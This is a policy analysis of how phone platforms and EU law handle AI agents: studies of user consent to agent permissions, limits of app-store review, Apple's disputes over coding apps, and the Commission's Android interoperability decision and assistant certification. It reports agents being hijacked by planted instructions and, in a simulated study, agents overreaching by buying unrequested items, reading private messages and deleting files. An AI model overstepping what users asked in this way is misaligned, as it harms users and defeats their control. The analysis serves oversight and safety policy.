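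Phone permissions have had mixed results. Early Android asked for them when the user installed an app. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that phone users often granted too much or too little because they didn't understand the request, the design misled them or they were tired of deciding. Most phone systems now ask when an app needs access. This works better for an app that occasionally needs the user's location than for an agent that may need many pieces of data for one errand.

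Wu and colleagues analyzed answers from 203 people in the US who were asked to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need, and participants saw a warning that this could happen. Nobody set every permission correctly, and only 18.7% got at least nine in ten right. Participants shared too much more often than too little, but they withheld passport information, which some tasks require, 54% of the time.

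When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time. That figure is a share of decisions, though Apple cites it as a share of users. When participants recognised that data was unnecessary, they refused to share it 62.5% of the time. People therefore judge a request better when they understand what the task needs, which a dishonest developer would try to obscure.

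Yan tested consent to actions as well as data. In a simulated day, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent that took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of controlling the agent:

- **Approving every action:** participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the requested actions go ahead.
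- **Approving only what a reviewing model flagged:** the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46.1% of them.
- **Setting rules in advance:** participants chose to allow, ask about or never permit spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action.

The rules did badly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Gemini's permission settings offer much the same choices, so users may also put off most decisions until the agent is about to act. Rules written in plain language also need software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan's prototype used a language model for this, and in a simulation it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

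Some approvals in the experiment were reasonable. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach only because nobody had requested it. But 35% let it read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. No real money or data was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own phones. The comparison with the rules group is also weaker because Yan assigned some late recruits only to that group.

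Both studies support Apple's view that people can't manage an agent's permissions unaided. Prompts still help, since asking users to approve each action stopped more than half of the overreach and interfered little with the work they wanted done. The platform owners' own assistants have the same weakness. Siri also relies on users to confirm actions, and Apple's proposed intermediary for rival assistants would ask for confirmation "where appropriate". Neither experiment asked people to approve the actions of a hijacked agent, so it is unclear how many would notice a stranger's address on an order they had requested.

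### Which harms need more than system controls?

An operating system can do more about hijacking than about other failures, because it can hold the resulting action for the user's approval. But this means more prompts, which the user may approve too readily. Models that resist planted instructions would help, because if an agent rarely proposed suspicious actions, the system could prompt only for unusual ones, and people would have more reason to read the prompts.

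Misreadings are mainly a problem for the model's developer to solve. An order for the wrong milk is within the agent's permissions, comes from an approved app and fits the task. The system can limit the damage by capping purchase amounts or asking the user before a deletion, but it can't determine what the user meant.

When a developer abuses access, the system can withhold data or cut the agent off, but it can't control data that has already reached the company's servers. The attack tests do not measure this harm, and Apple's warnings about "data-hungry companies" are predictions. They are plausible because Wu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that third-party tools for AI agents often collect more data than they need, including sensitive data that the platforms prohibit. Controlling what a company does with data after the user has agreed to share it requires an authority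 that can investigate and punish the company. The European Commission points out that EU data protection law continues to apply. A dishonest company's agent could resist every planted instruction and still misuse what it reads, so a safety check has to examine the company as well as the software.

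## Can app review keep unsafe agents off phones?

App review examines both the developer and the software, so it could stop a dishonest company's agent before anyone installs it. But it was designed for programs that stay the same between approved versions, and an agent's behavior can change from day to day without any change to the app on the phone.

### From submission to removal

Suppose a small company wants to offer a grocery agent as an ordinary app. In both stores, it goes through roughly the same stages:

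1. The company opens a developer account and proves its identity. Google is stricter with personal accounts. In Caddora's *17 App Store and Google Play rejections in three months* (2026), a developer who works alone reports that Google wouldn't release an app until 12 testers had spent 14 days in a closed trial.
2. Software scans the app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* describe a scan for malware and other threats to safety, security and privacy.
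3. A person tries the app. Apple promises that experts review every app in its store, while Google combines automated checks with human ones. Apple requires the developer to supply a working login or a demo mode, keep its servers running during the review and explain any feature that isn't obvious.
4. The store releases the app. Each new version goes back through review.
5. If the app later breaks a rule, the platform owner can demand a fix, remove the app or close the developer's account.

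Removing an app from a store doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. In serious cases, Google's Play Protect, a scanner built into most Android phones, can disable or delete a harmful installed app, and Apple can stop one from launching. These measures would stop a malicious grocery agent quickly, but only after someone had noticed the harm.

### Apps from outside the stores

In the EU and Japan, developers can distribute iPhone apps through other companies' stores, and in the EU also from their own websites. Apple still has to approve each app through a narrower review called notarization. Under Apple's guidelines, notarized apps must follow the rules on hidden features, downloaded code and privacy, but not most of the rules on offensive content or on whether an app is useful enough. A developer whose agent Apple rejects for downloading new features therefore can't avoid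 that rule by moving to a rival store.

Android has long let people install apps from outside Google Play. In August 2025, Google announced that certified Android phones would block these apps unless their developers had verified their identity. It scheduled the change for September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and from 2027 in other countries. Google later promised a slower route for experienced users who want to install apps from unverified developers.

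Google compared developer verification to an airport's identity check, which is separate from the search of the bags. Verification helps against companies that abuse their access, because a banned developer has a harder time returning under a new name. It does not test whether an honest developer's agent follows instructions hidden in a product review.

### Which rules apply to agents?

Apple's guideline 2.5.2 is the most restrictive for agents. It requires apps to be self-contained and forbids them to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Apps that teach programming have a limited exception if users can see and edit all the code. The rule is meant to stop developers from showing reviewers one program and running another later.

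An agent doesn't break this rule just by using a model on a server. When the model replies "add two cartons of milk", the app receives data and acts on it with code that Apple has already reviewed. The rule is less clear if the agent writes a short program to compare prices per litre and runs it inside the app. The program is new code, but whether it "changes functionality" is a matter of judgement. Apple's developer licence is somewhat looser. 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps* explains that the licence lets an app download certain kinds of code if they don't change the app's primary purpose.

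Apple's Guideline 4.7 lets apps offer some software that isn't built into them, including chatbots, plug-ins and small web-based programs called mini apps. The app's developer is responsible for all of this software. The app can't give it access to the iPhone's functions without Apple's permission, and needs the user's explicit consent each time it shares data or privacy permissions with an individual piece of software. In Apple's store, the developer must also provide an index of all the software the app offers. A developer can list a catalogue of games, but can't list in advance the mini apps that an agent writes for each request.

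Apple's Guideline 5.1.2(i) requires developers to disclose when they share personal data with third-party AI and to get permission first, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* (Sifaoui, 2025) adds that an app that shares data without consent may be removed from the App Store. A supermarket's app, for example, must ask customers before sending their shopping histories to OpenAI. When someone types the same history into ChatGPT, OpenAI is the app's developer rather than a third party, so Apple's general rules on collecting data matter more. Those rules also require consent, and they limit an app to the data its task needs.

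Apple has left these three rules unchanged while rewriting others. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that the wording of the three rules did not change in Apple's June 2026 revision. The changes Apple listed in October concerned other rules.

Google Play targets agents more directly by forbidding apps to use Android's accessibility service to plan and carry out actions autonomously. This removes the only way for agents in Google's store to access other Android apps without a system privilege. The rule is easier to enforce than a ban on "unsafe" agents because apps must declare that they use the service, but it also excludes careful agents, as the block in Advanced Protection mode does.

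### What a reviewer cannot test

Suppose the grocery agent passes review, and a week later the company switches to a cheaper model on its server. The app on the phone doesn't change, so Apple and Google have no new version to inspect. Models differed widely in the hijacking tests by Chen and colleagues, so the switch could make an approved agent much easier to hijack without Apple or Google knowing.

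Even if the model never changes, a short test will miss most occasional failures. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that a reviewer sees no failure in *n* independent tries is:

P(no failure seen) = (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that gets one order in 50 wrong has an 82% chance of completing ten test orders without a mistake. A reviewer would need about 149 orders to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Hijacking is even harder to catch this way, because the reviewer would have to plant the right kind of instruction in the right place.

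Reviewers also can't check code that an agent writes for itself, because it doesn't exist when they look at the app. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) points out that Apple designed its review for static apps. Apple's Guideline 2.5.2 addresses the problem by banning much of this code, which also rules out harmless uses.

In October 2026, Apple added guideline 2.5.19 against "bait-and-switch" apps, which hide their real purpose during review and reveal it after approval. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), developers who do this can lose their accounts as well as their apps. The rule gives Apple a clear basis for punishing deception, but it is poorly suited to the grocery company, which only changed its supplier and did not deceive anyone.

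Reviewers can still check the parts of an agent that stay fixed. They can see whether a grocery app asks for the microphone without needing it. They could also check whether the confirmation before a purchase is written into the app's code, as in Apple's tea-shop example, or is only an instruction to the model. If it is in the code, a new model on the server can't remove it. Checking the code would be a more useful test than placing a few sample orders and seeing whether they arrive.

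### The dispute over coding apps

Apple's first big dispute over self-written code was about "vibe coding" apps, which let people describe a program in everyday language and have AI write it. Apps such as Replit let users try the new program straight away in a web view, a small browser window inside the app. This meant that the app was running code Apple had not reviewed.

In March 2026, The Information reported that Apple was blocking updates to the coding apps Replit and Vibecode. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps [Updated]* (2026) relays the report along with Apple's reply that it has no rule against vibe coding and was applying guideline 2.5.2. Apple seemed ready to accept Replit's update if previews opened in an external browser. Its reviewers told Vibecode that they would probably approve its update if the app could no longer create software for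 Apple devices.

The second condition is hard to explain by guideline 2.5.2 alone. Moving a preview to a browser takes the unreviewed program out of the reviewed app. But barring an app from producing iPhone software isn't needed to keep unreviewed programs out of Apple's store, because developers must submit that software for review anyway. Apple also has a commercial reason to restrict coding apps, since they compete with its own programming tool, Xcode.

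A smaller app called Anything fared worse. By its developers' account, Apple approved it in 2025, began blocking its updates in December and rejected four technical fixes. One fix moved previews to a web browser, the change Apple reportedly wanted from Replit. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement [Updated]* (2026) reports that Apple blocked that update and pulled the app. AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store* reports that Anything returned on 3 April and had disappeared again by the following Monday. Its developers then let people request an app by text message and have it built in the cloud, where Apple's review didn't apply.

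Vercel's v0, another coding app, didn't face the same limits, according to *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026), a blog post that collects developers' reactions. The post also asks why Apple was blocking updates if the apps had broken a longstanding rule from the start. Apple approved another rival, Lovable, while Replit was still waiting. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, denied that his app downloaded new code after approval and said he was willing to prove it in court, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026).

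On 15 May, Replit released its first iPhone update in four months. Masad said that the two companies had "worked things out". Neither company explained whether Replit had changed its previews or Apple had changed its position, so other developers couldn't tell what Apple would accept. Apple says it usually explains violations to developers and works with them on fixes, and that it kept in regular contact during the March dispute, but Masad complained that Replit got no clear feedback.

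Apple had a legitimate concern, because an app that can run any program its user describes could become a way around every other check in the store. But the cases that became public suggest that Apple applied the rule unevenly, and developers need to know what a safety rule requires in order to follow it.

Also in May, The Information reported that Apple was designing a system to admit agent apps while keeping its security and privacy standards. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* says that Apple wanted to prevent problems such as rogue agents deleting people's content, but doesn't explain how the system would work. An announcement seemed possible at Apple's developer conference in June, but the store changes Apple presented there were mostly commercial, such as subscription bundles spanning several developers, according to The Next Web's *Apple’s WWDC 2026 App Store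 changes let independent developers bundle subscriptions together* (2026). Apple also revised the guidelines that day, but added no rules specifically for agents.

By December, Apple had discussed a separate App Store for AI agents, according to a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman described in Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]*. Downloading an iPhone app could automatically install a companion agent. A supermarket's app might come with the supermarket's agent, for example, and Apple could review the two together. But users would no longer choose whether to install an agent, so Apple would need to ask them at some other point what the agent may do.

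### How much review can Apple do?

The clearest public view of Apple's review team came from a 2021 trial, in which Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's control of its store. An Apple executive testified that about 500 people reviewed some 100,000 submissions a week, which works out to 40 per reviewer per working day, or about 12 minutes each. Epic also produced messages in which an Apple fraud engineer compared the review team's defences to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. His remark was one insider's opinion, but 12 minutes is clearly too short for 149 grocery orders.

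The workload has since almost quadrupled. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the 12 weeks to October 2026 (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). Much of the growth is recent, because AI tools have made apps easy to produce. *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported in July that submissions had doubled that year. With the same 500 reviewers, each submission would now get about three minutes. Apple may have hired more people, and it has expanded its use of automation, so the real figure could be quite different. Any plan to test agents at length would compete with these submissions for reviewers' time.

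Apple says reviews take 1.5 days on average, or 14 hours for minor updates, but several small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that they had waited weeks. Both can be true because Apple prioritizes updates to existing apps and holds some new apps for extra scrutiny. The studios also described rejections that appeared to be automated and wrong, saying Apple had ignored test accounts and marked games as copies because they shared a common style of play. The studios were anonymous and had chosen to complain, so their experience may not be typical. One studio with an established game said it had noticed no change.

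The same developers found Google Play's reviews as fast as before, and one had five apps waiting for Apple's review that Google had approved within 24 hours. Speed alone doesn't show which store is better at catching unsafe apps, because Google may be more efficient or may check apps less closely.

Much of what reviewers catch has little to do with safety. The developer of Caddora logged 13 rejections by Apple in three months, seven of them over the name, words or pictures in the store listing. Google rejected the same developer four times. This is one person's record, but it shows how a store can frequently reject apps without testing what they do.

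Both companies publish large totals for the abuse they stop. According to its *App Store* news page, Apple blocked more than $2.2 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2025. It also terminated 193,000 developer accounts last year (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*). Google reported that in 2024 it blocked 2.36 million rule-breaking apps from its store and banned 158,000 developer accounts. These figures show that review stops a great deal of abuse, and phones would be more dangerous without it. But we can't tell from them how well review works, because neither company reports how many harmful apps it missed, and a rising total could mean either better detection or more attempts.

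Mistakes that keep acceptable apps out of the store are also hard to count. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *App Removed from store, though the most recent version approved/whitelisted for sale* (2026), a developer describes receiving a warning about objectionable content and submitting a corrected version, which Apple approved. The app was still removed, apparently because an automatic system had acted on the old warning.

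### Nudify apps and Grok

Outsiders can sometimes find what review has missed. "Nudify" apps use AI to turn photographs of people into fake nude images without their consent. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, counted 47 of them in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. In April, it found that search suggestions and advertisements in Apple's store were steering people to such apps (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*).

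When Apple named nonconsensual intimate images in its guidelines in October, it said that its ban on pornographic material had long covered nudify apps, so the failure was mainly one of detection. Some apps had appeared harmless during review and revealed the feature later, which is why Apple announced the bait-and-switch rule on the same day. Hidden features are a weaker excuse for the advertisements and search suggestions, because Apple runs those systems itself and a watchdog with no inside access found the apps through them.

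A nudify app is also easier to judge than an agent. Anyone can upload a test photograph and see what the app does, and almost nobody would defend the result. A reviewer or watchdog would find it much harder to identify an agent that usually orders the right groceries but occasionally leaks an address.

Grok's misuse was easy to detect. In January 2026, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI was producing sexualised images of real people at their harassers' request, and newspapers around the world were covering it. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both Grok and Musk's social network, X, from their stores, but the apps stayed. Apple did threaten to remove Grok under guideline 1.2, its rule on user-generated content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

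Threatening removal may have been reasonable, because removing a popular app affects millions of people who use it harmlessly, and the threat gives the developer a reason to fix the problem. In June, Apple wrote this approach into guideline 1.2. Under the guideline, Apple asks the developer to remove the content and submit a plan for improvement, and may take the app down until the developer complies. Apple can remove an app immediately for egregious or repeated violations.

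Apple has acted faster against smaller developers. It removed the app Anything while the developer was trying to comply with a rule about previews. 404 Media's *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App* describes how Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, in 2025, reportedly after pressure from the Justice Department. The three cases show that Apple's response depends on more than the severity of the harm, but they involved different rules and pressures, so they don't prove that Apple favours large companies. The most widely used agents will come from companies at least as large as xAI, and removing one of them would cut off far more people than removing Anything did.

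## What must Google open to rival agents in the EU, and which safeguards may it keep?

An agent must pass app review to reach an Android phone, but it then still lacks most of the access that Gemini has. In the EU, Google must end that difference by August 2027. The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 (case DMA.100220) lists 11 Android features that Google must share with other companies' assistants. For five of these features, Google may first require proof that an assistant is safe.

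### Article 6(7) and the integrity exception

Article 6(7) of the DMA applies to every gatekeeper with a designated operating system. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* lists these gatekeepers as Google for Android, Apple for iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft for Windows. If Gemini can read the screen to answer a question, Article 6(7) requires Google to let other assistants do so too.

The integrity exception lets the gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to ensure that this access "does not compromise the integrity of the operating system" or of the gatekeeper's virtual assistant, hardware and software features. The gatekeeper must justify each measure. Google therefore couldn't deny all rivals screen access on the grounds that some might steal data if a security test would protect users just as well. The exception refers to integrity but not to security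 or privacy, which became important when the Commission applied it to Apple.

The article doesn't specify how a wake word or a virtual display should work, so the Commission used a specification decision to set out the details. It opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 and had six months to finish. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) describes the draft, which the Commission sent to Google and published on 27 April. Google could see other companies' responses and reply to them.

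### The 11 features

The European Commission sorts the features by the four things an agent needs: invocation, context, actions and resources. The last column marks the restricted features.

| Need | Feature | What a rival assistant gains | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | A quick way to start it from any screen | No |
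| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Activation by voice, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | One place to search data that apps and the user choose to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Unprompted suggestions based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
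| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Structured actions in other apps, including eight of Google's | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Control of other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Control of settings such as brightness and Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Gemini Nano, with the performance that Google's services get | No |
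| Resources | On-device model implementation | Its own model on the phone, on the same hardware terms as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | The same rules for running in the background as Google's apps | No |

The eight Google apps are Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Published feature counts differ because the April draft listed access to Google's apps as a separate feature. Wolters Kluwer still lists it separately and counts 12, while the Commission now includes it in structured integration and counts 11. The Commission dropped the draft's 13th feature, which would have let any app contribute to Android's own proactive suggestions. But rival assistants will be able to make their own suggestions, such as showing a flight number when someone asks for it in a message.

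### What equal access means in practice

Google must give rivals "equally effective" access, so a rival's assistant should work as well as Google's even if the technology behind it differs. Google can't make users go through cumbersome settings or require a rival's assistant to be the default before it gets access. It must provide documentation and testing tools, and when it adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time. If Google creates a new feature beyond those 11, Article 6(7) still applies, but the decision doesn't specify how.

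The measures also cover Android phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and other manufacturers. Google must do the work itself rather than leave it to them, and nobody has to add a chip to a phone that lacks one. Rivals will get Gemini's tools, but manufacturers can still choose which assistant to preinstall and sell that position, so many users will find Gemini already set up on a new phone.

The present limits can make a wake word, such as "Hey Google", much less practical for a rival's assistant than for Google's. *A big win for Android interoperability* (Nibeaudeau, 2026) describes an attempt to add one to Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling smart homes. In Google's own system, a low-power chip listens for the wake word in an isolated process with no network access, and a stronger model on the main processor then confirms the match. Home Assistant couldn't use the chip, so its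 app had to listen on the main processor. Battery use rose from about 1% to 15%, the microphone indicator stayed on all day, and the app needed full access to the microphone. Users also had to replace Gemini with Home Assistant as their default assistant.

Nibeaudeau develops the app and advised the Commission, so he has an interest in the outcome. But his example shows that closing a feature to rivals can make their apps less private as well as less convenient. Under the decision, Home Assistant could use the isolated process and would receive no audio until the phone detected its wake word. Screen automation has no equally simple solution, because an agent has to see the supermarket's app before it can order from it.

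Users must be able to give explicit consent before an assistant uses any of the features. Google must give other companies the same access to ambient data as its own services, under the same conditions for user consent and awareness. According to Nibeaudeau, Google can also show privacy indicators and let users revoke a particular assistant's access. These safeguards are useful but limited, because people often approved overreach in Yan's experiment.

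### How an assistant becomes qualified

Suppose the small grocery company from the previous section wants its agent to add items to a basket in the supermarket's app. It can use a structured action or screen automation, and both are restricted features. If Google uses its right to set conditions, the company must get its agent certified as a Qualified AI assistant. The timetable would be:

1. By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms so that the Commission and other companies can comment.
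2. By 1 May 2027, Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications.
3. The company receives a decision within four weeks of applying. If it applied on the first day, it would have an answer by 29 May.
4. By 1 August 2027 at the latest, Google makes the features available in Android 18, the next major version.

Google must let rivals use their own wake words by August 2027, but it has until 1 August 2028, with Android 19, to let several assistants listen at once. Someone could then use "Hey Google" for groceries and "Okay Nabu", Home Assistant's wake word, for the lights.

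Google writes the terms, but the conditions must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. It can't add commercial requirements, which presumably rules out demanding a share of revenue. Wolters Kluwer quotes examples from paragraph 125 of the measures, and they cover three different matters:

- **What the assistant can do:** it needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on the user's intent autonomously.
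- **How safe the assistant is:** it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include indirect prompt injection.
- **How the developer works:** the company must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have "policies and processes to monitor and assess" its assistant's resilience.

The reasoning requirement has little to do with safety. A simple assistant that follows fixed commands may be much harder to hijack than one that reasons, but might not qualify. Services that don't use AI can apply for the same features through a separate process.

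The safety condition makes more sense, but its effect depends on a pass mark that nobody has set. Chen and colleagues hijacked agents built on every model they tested, so a limit on successful attacks could exclude every assistant or none, depending on how strict it is. Google has to draft its terms without much help from existing standards. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026), Kleidermacher and Liderman, two of Google's Android security managers, point out that the European standards body ETSI published its baseline for securing AI only in December 2025, and that it doesn't address threats specific to agents.

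Conditions about the developer are the hardest to measure, but they help when a company changes its model after the test, which is also a problem for app review. If the company has to test each new model and respond to attacks, the certificate still offers some protection after the change. The terms could make this condition more precise by requiring the company to keep test records that a certifier can inspect.

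### How independent are the certifiers?

Sources differ on who will certify assistants. The European Commission says independent third parties will do it "along with Google", PPC Land describes the certifiers only as independent, and Wolters Kluwer describes a regime run by Google. Google's managers complain that the outside bodies, which the measures call trusted certification authorities, could admit an assistant without Google's oversight.

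Paragraph 134 of the measures, as Wolters Kluwer reports it, largely resolves the disagreement. Google approves the trusted certification authorities and appoints the body that hears appeals, but an approved authority can certify an assistant on its own, so the grocery company could get a certificate without persuading Google's staff. The authority would still depend on the approval of Google, which competes with the companies the authority assesses. An authority that passed many strong rivals to Gemini might worry about losing that approval, unless the final terms limit when Google can withdraw it.

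The same problem affects appeals. If Google rejects the grocery agent, the company behind it can appeal only to a body that Google has chosen. That body could still be fair if it had a fixed term and published its reasons. The company could also complain to the Commission, but by then it might have lost months in a fast-moving market.

Google can also temporarily suspend a Qualified AI assistant's access to the restricted features if there is a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that could cause users immediate harm (paragraph 131). Google needs a power like this because an agent that leaks passwords could harm users before a hearing took place. But Wolters Kluwer notes that the measures don't specify how strong the evidence must be, and that Google's automatic abuse detection has wrongly flagged apps before. A mistaken suspension would cut off a rival's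 customers from these features while Gemini kept working.

Apps may also be able to get access without certification. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that the Commission requires Google to let users bypass the qualification process and give any app a feature such as screen automation. The Commission's guide to the decision doesn't mention this. If Google's description is right, certification is a strong default but not a requirement. A bypass would limit Google's ability to shut out a rival, but a scammer could talk a user through it over the phone.

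### What changed between April and July

The final measures give Google more time and more freedom than the draft did.

| Subject | Draft, April 2026 | Final measures, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 11 |
| Screening | No category of restricted features | Five restricted features, for which Google may require certification |
| Deadlines | Early 2027 | 1 August 2027, or 1 August 2028 for concurrent wake words |
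| Technical method | Google must open particular programming interfaces | For several features, Google must provide equivalent functions by a method it chooses |
| Public reporting | Public versions of five kinds of progress report | Public version of the final report on each feature, and of others if the Commission asks |

The technical change is clearest in the rules on wake words. The draft required Google to create or open an application programming interface (API) through which developers could register their own wake words. An API is a documented set of commands that one program can use to call another. The final measures require only that developers be able to register their own wake words, though Google must still document the APIs relevant to the measures.

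Wolters Kluwer argues that compliance is harder to check when Google must provide equivalent results rather than particular APIs. Any developer can call an API and compare the result with the documentation, but checking for equivalent results requires testing a rival's assistant against Gemini, and the Commission has limited staff to do this. However, an API can be available and still perform badly, so a rule about results may be harder to evade if someone does the testing. Nibeaudeau notes that Google's solutions for rivals must match its own on ease of use, speed and energy consumption, all of which outsiders can measure.

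The reduction in public reporting is harder to defend. Google still has to report its progress to the Commission every month, but rivals won't automatically see most of those reports. A developer who knew in March that Google planned an unworkable design could object before the August deadline. With less information, developers may not discover the problem until Android 18 reaches phones, and the Commission will have to find more faults itself.

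### The conflict with the Apple decision

The Commission took a much stricter view of screening in an earlier specification decision, dated 19 March 2025, in which it told Apple how to open iOS features to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. Wolters Kluwer quotes several passages from that decision that are hard to reconcile with the Android measures.

In 2025, the Commission said that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It explained that the article does not call for an individual examination of each company. In 2026, however, the Commission allowed such an examination for the five restricted features.

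The Commission also read the integrity exception narrowly in the Apple case. It found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access but chose integrity alone. Apple couldn't justify a measure by saying that other companies couldn't be trusted because they weren't Apple, since outsiders can't verify a gatekeeper's trust in another company. Yet the Commission now lets Google set "privacy, security and integrity standards" for assistants, including conditions that developers stay informed and have good internal policies.

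Wolters Kluwer's commentary calls this a "blatant contradiction" and also objects on competition grounds. The five restricted features let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it, so they are the ones a rival most needs to match Gemini. Until the grocery agent is certified, it may be able to hear the user ask for milk but not add it to the basket.

The same commentary suggests in reply that agents may pose a different kind of risk from headphones. The evidence on hijacking supports this. Headphones may leak the audio they pick up, but an agent can read a stranger's message in one app and then send money or documents through another. Treating agents more strictly than headphones would then reflect a real difference in risk, and wouldn't by itself be unfair to Apple.

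This reply is a good argument for screening agents, but it doesn't explain why Google should do the screening. The Commission's 2025 objection to unverifiable discretion still applies when a gatekeeper decides whether a competitor has adequate policies. Outside certifiers and published criteria reduce that discretion, and a test with recorded attacks would reduce it further. Whether the two decisions are legally consistent depends on how the Commission justifies the difference, and it had not yet published its full reasoning when it released the measures in July.

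The Commission's change of position could also matter beyond Android. Apple can cite it when asking for more control over agents on the iPhone.

### Google's objections

On the day the decision came out, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argued that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the decision removes this safeguard. But only companies that have a deal with a phone maker can get this vetting, and the statement does not mention the certification that Google is allowed to require.

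Kleidermacher and Liderman gave a more detailed account in August, welcoming certification as progress but wanting Google and phone makers to have the final say over approving, suspending and revoking certificates. Wolters Kluwer reports that Google already has the power to revoke them, so the sharpest disagreement is over approval. Google sees threats across many Android phones that an outside laboratory can't, so certifiers have a reason to consult it. But a final veto would go further, letting Google reject an assistant that had met every published condition.

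Their objection about ambient data is stronger. The Commission lets Google restrict who may change a phone's brightness, but not who may receive a continuous stream from its microphone, camera and screen. It's hard to see why changing the brightness is more sensitive. The reason may be that an app that only receives data can't act on a hidden instruction, but that doesn't stop a company from misusing recordings. Google can still ask for consent on the same terms as for its own services.

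Google's managers also cite $442 billion in global scam losses in one year and a rise in fraud that uses AI. These figures show why criminals would want deep access to phones, but not how much harm certified rival assistants would cause, because none exist yet. Twelve people from security companies, consultancies and testing laboratories signed the post's call for the Commission to consult experts. Several work for businesses that certify products, so they have relevant expertise but might also gain work from a certification scheme.

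Another objection is based on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to design products securely and limit their exposure to attack. The testing company DEKRA, quoted in the Google post, sees a direct conflict between the Act and a decision that opens powerful functions to more companies. The Commission replies that the Act continues to apply. Google can comply with both laws where it can open a feature and still isolate it, as with the wake word. The conflict is more serious for screen automation, because each additional agent that controls other apps gives attackers another way in. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposed in April that deep access should depend on certification under the Act. The final measures also allow for certification, but on terms that Google drafts.

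Some critics question the decision's scope as well as its safety. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), by the US think tank ITIF, objects that the Commission designated Android as a gatekeeper service but is using that designation to shape the market for AI services. This is true, but Article 6(7) is meant to help companies that depend on another company's operating system to offer their own products or services. The Apple decision likewise opened iOS to makers of headphones and watches.

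The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). The measures can reduce the risks of opening Android, but for agents, at least, the research on hijacking and consent doesn't support so strong an assurance.

Nibeaudeau makes a better case for the decision. He points out that Google's own services already use these capabilities, and argues that isolation, revocable permissions and other technical safeguards should apply to every company. But he quotes Google's warning about data exposed "without user knowledge or consent" a little unfairly, as if it concerned Android assistants, when it was about a separate order to share search data.

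### The challenge in court

Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Commission's Android decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26; Digital Policy Alert, 2026). A partial annulment could remove one measure, such as the rule on ambient data, and leave the others in force.

Google's stated grounds, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, are that the Commission's orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans. Google is challenging the search-data order separately, and most of its public comments in September were about that case, as is the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The comments therefore reveal little about how Google will challenge the Android measures in court. The 2025 Apple decision could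 be awkward for both sides, because Google wants more control over certification than the Commission has given it, while the Commission's earlier reasoning suggests that a gatekeeper should have less than that.

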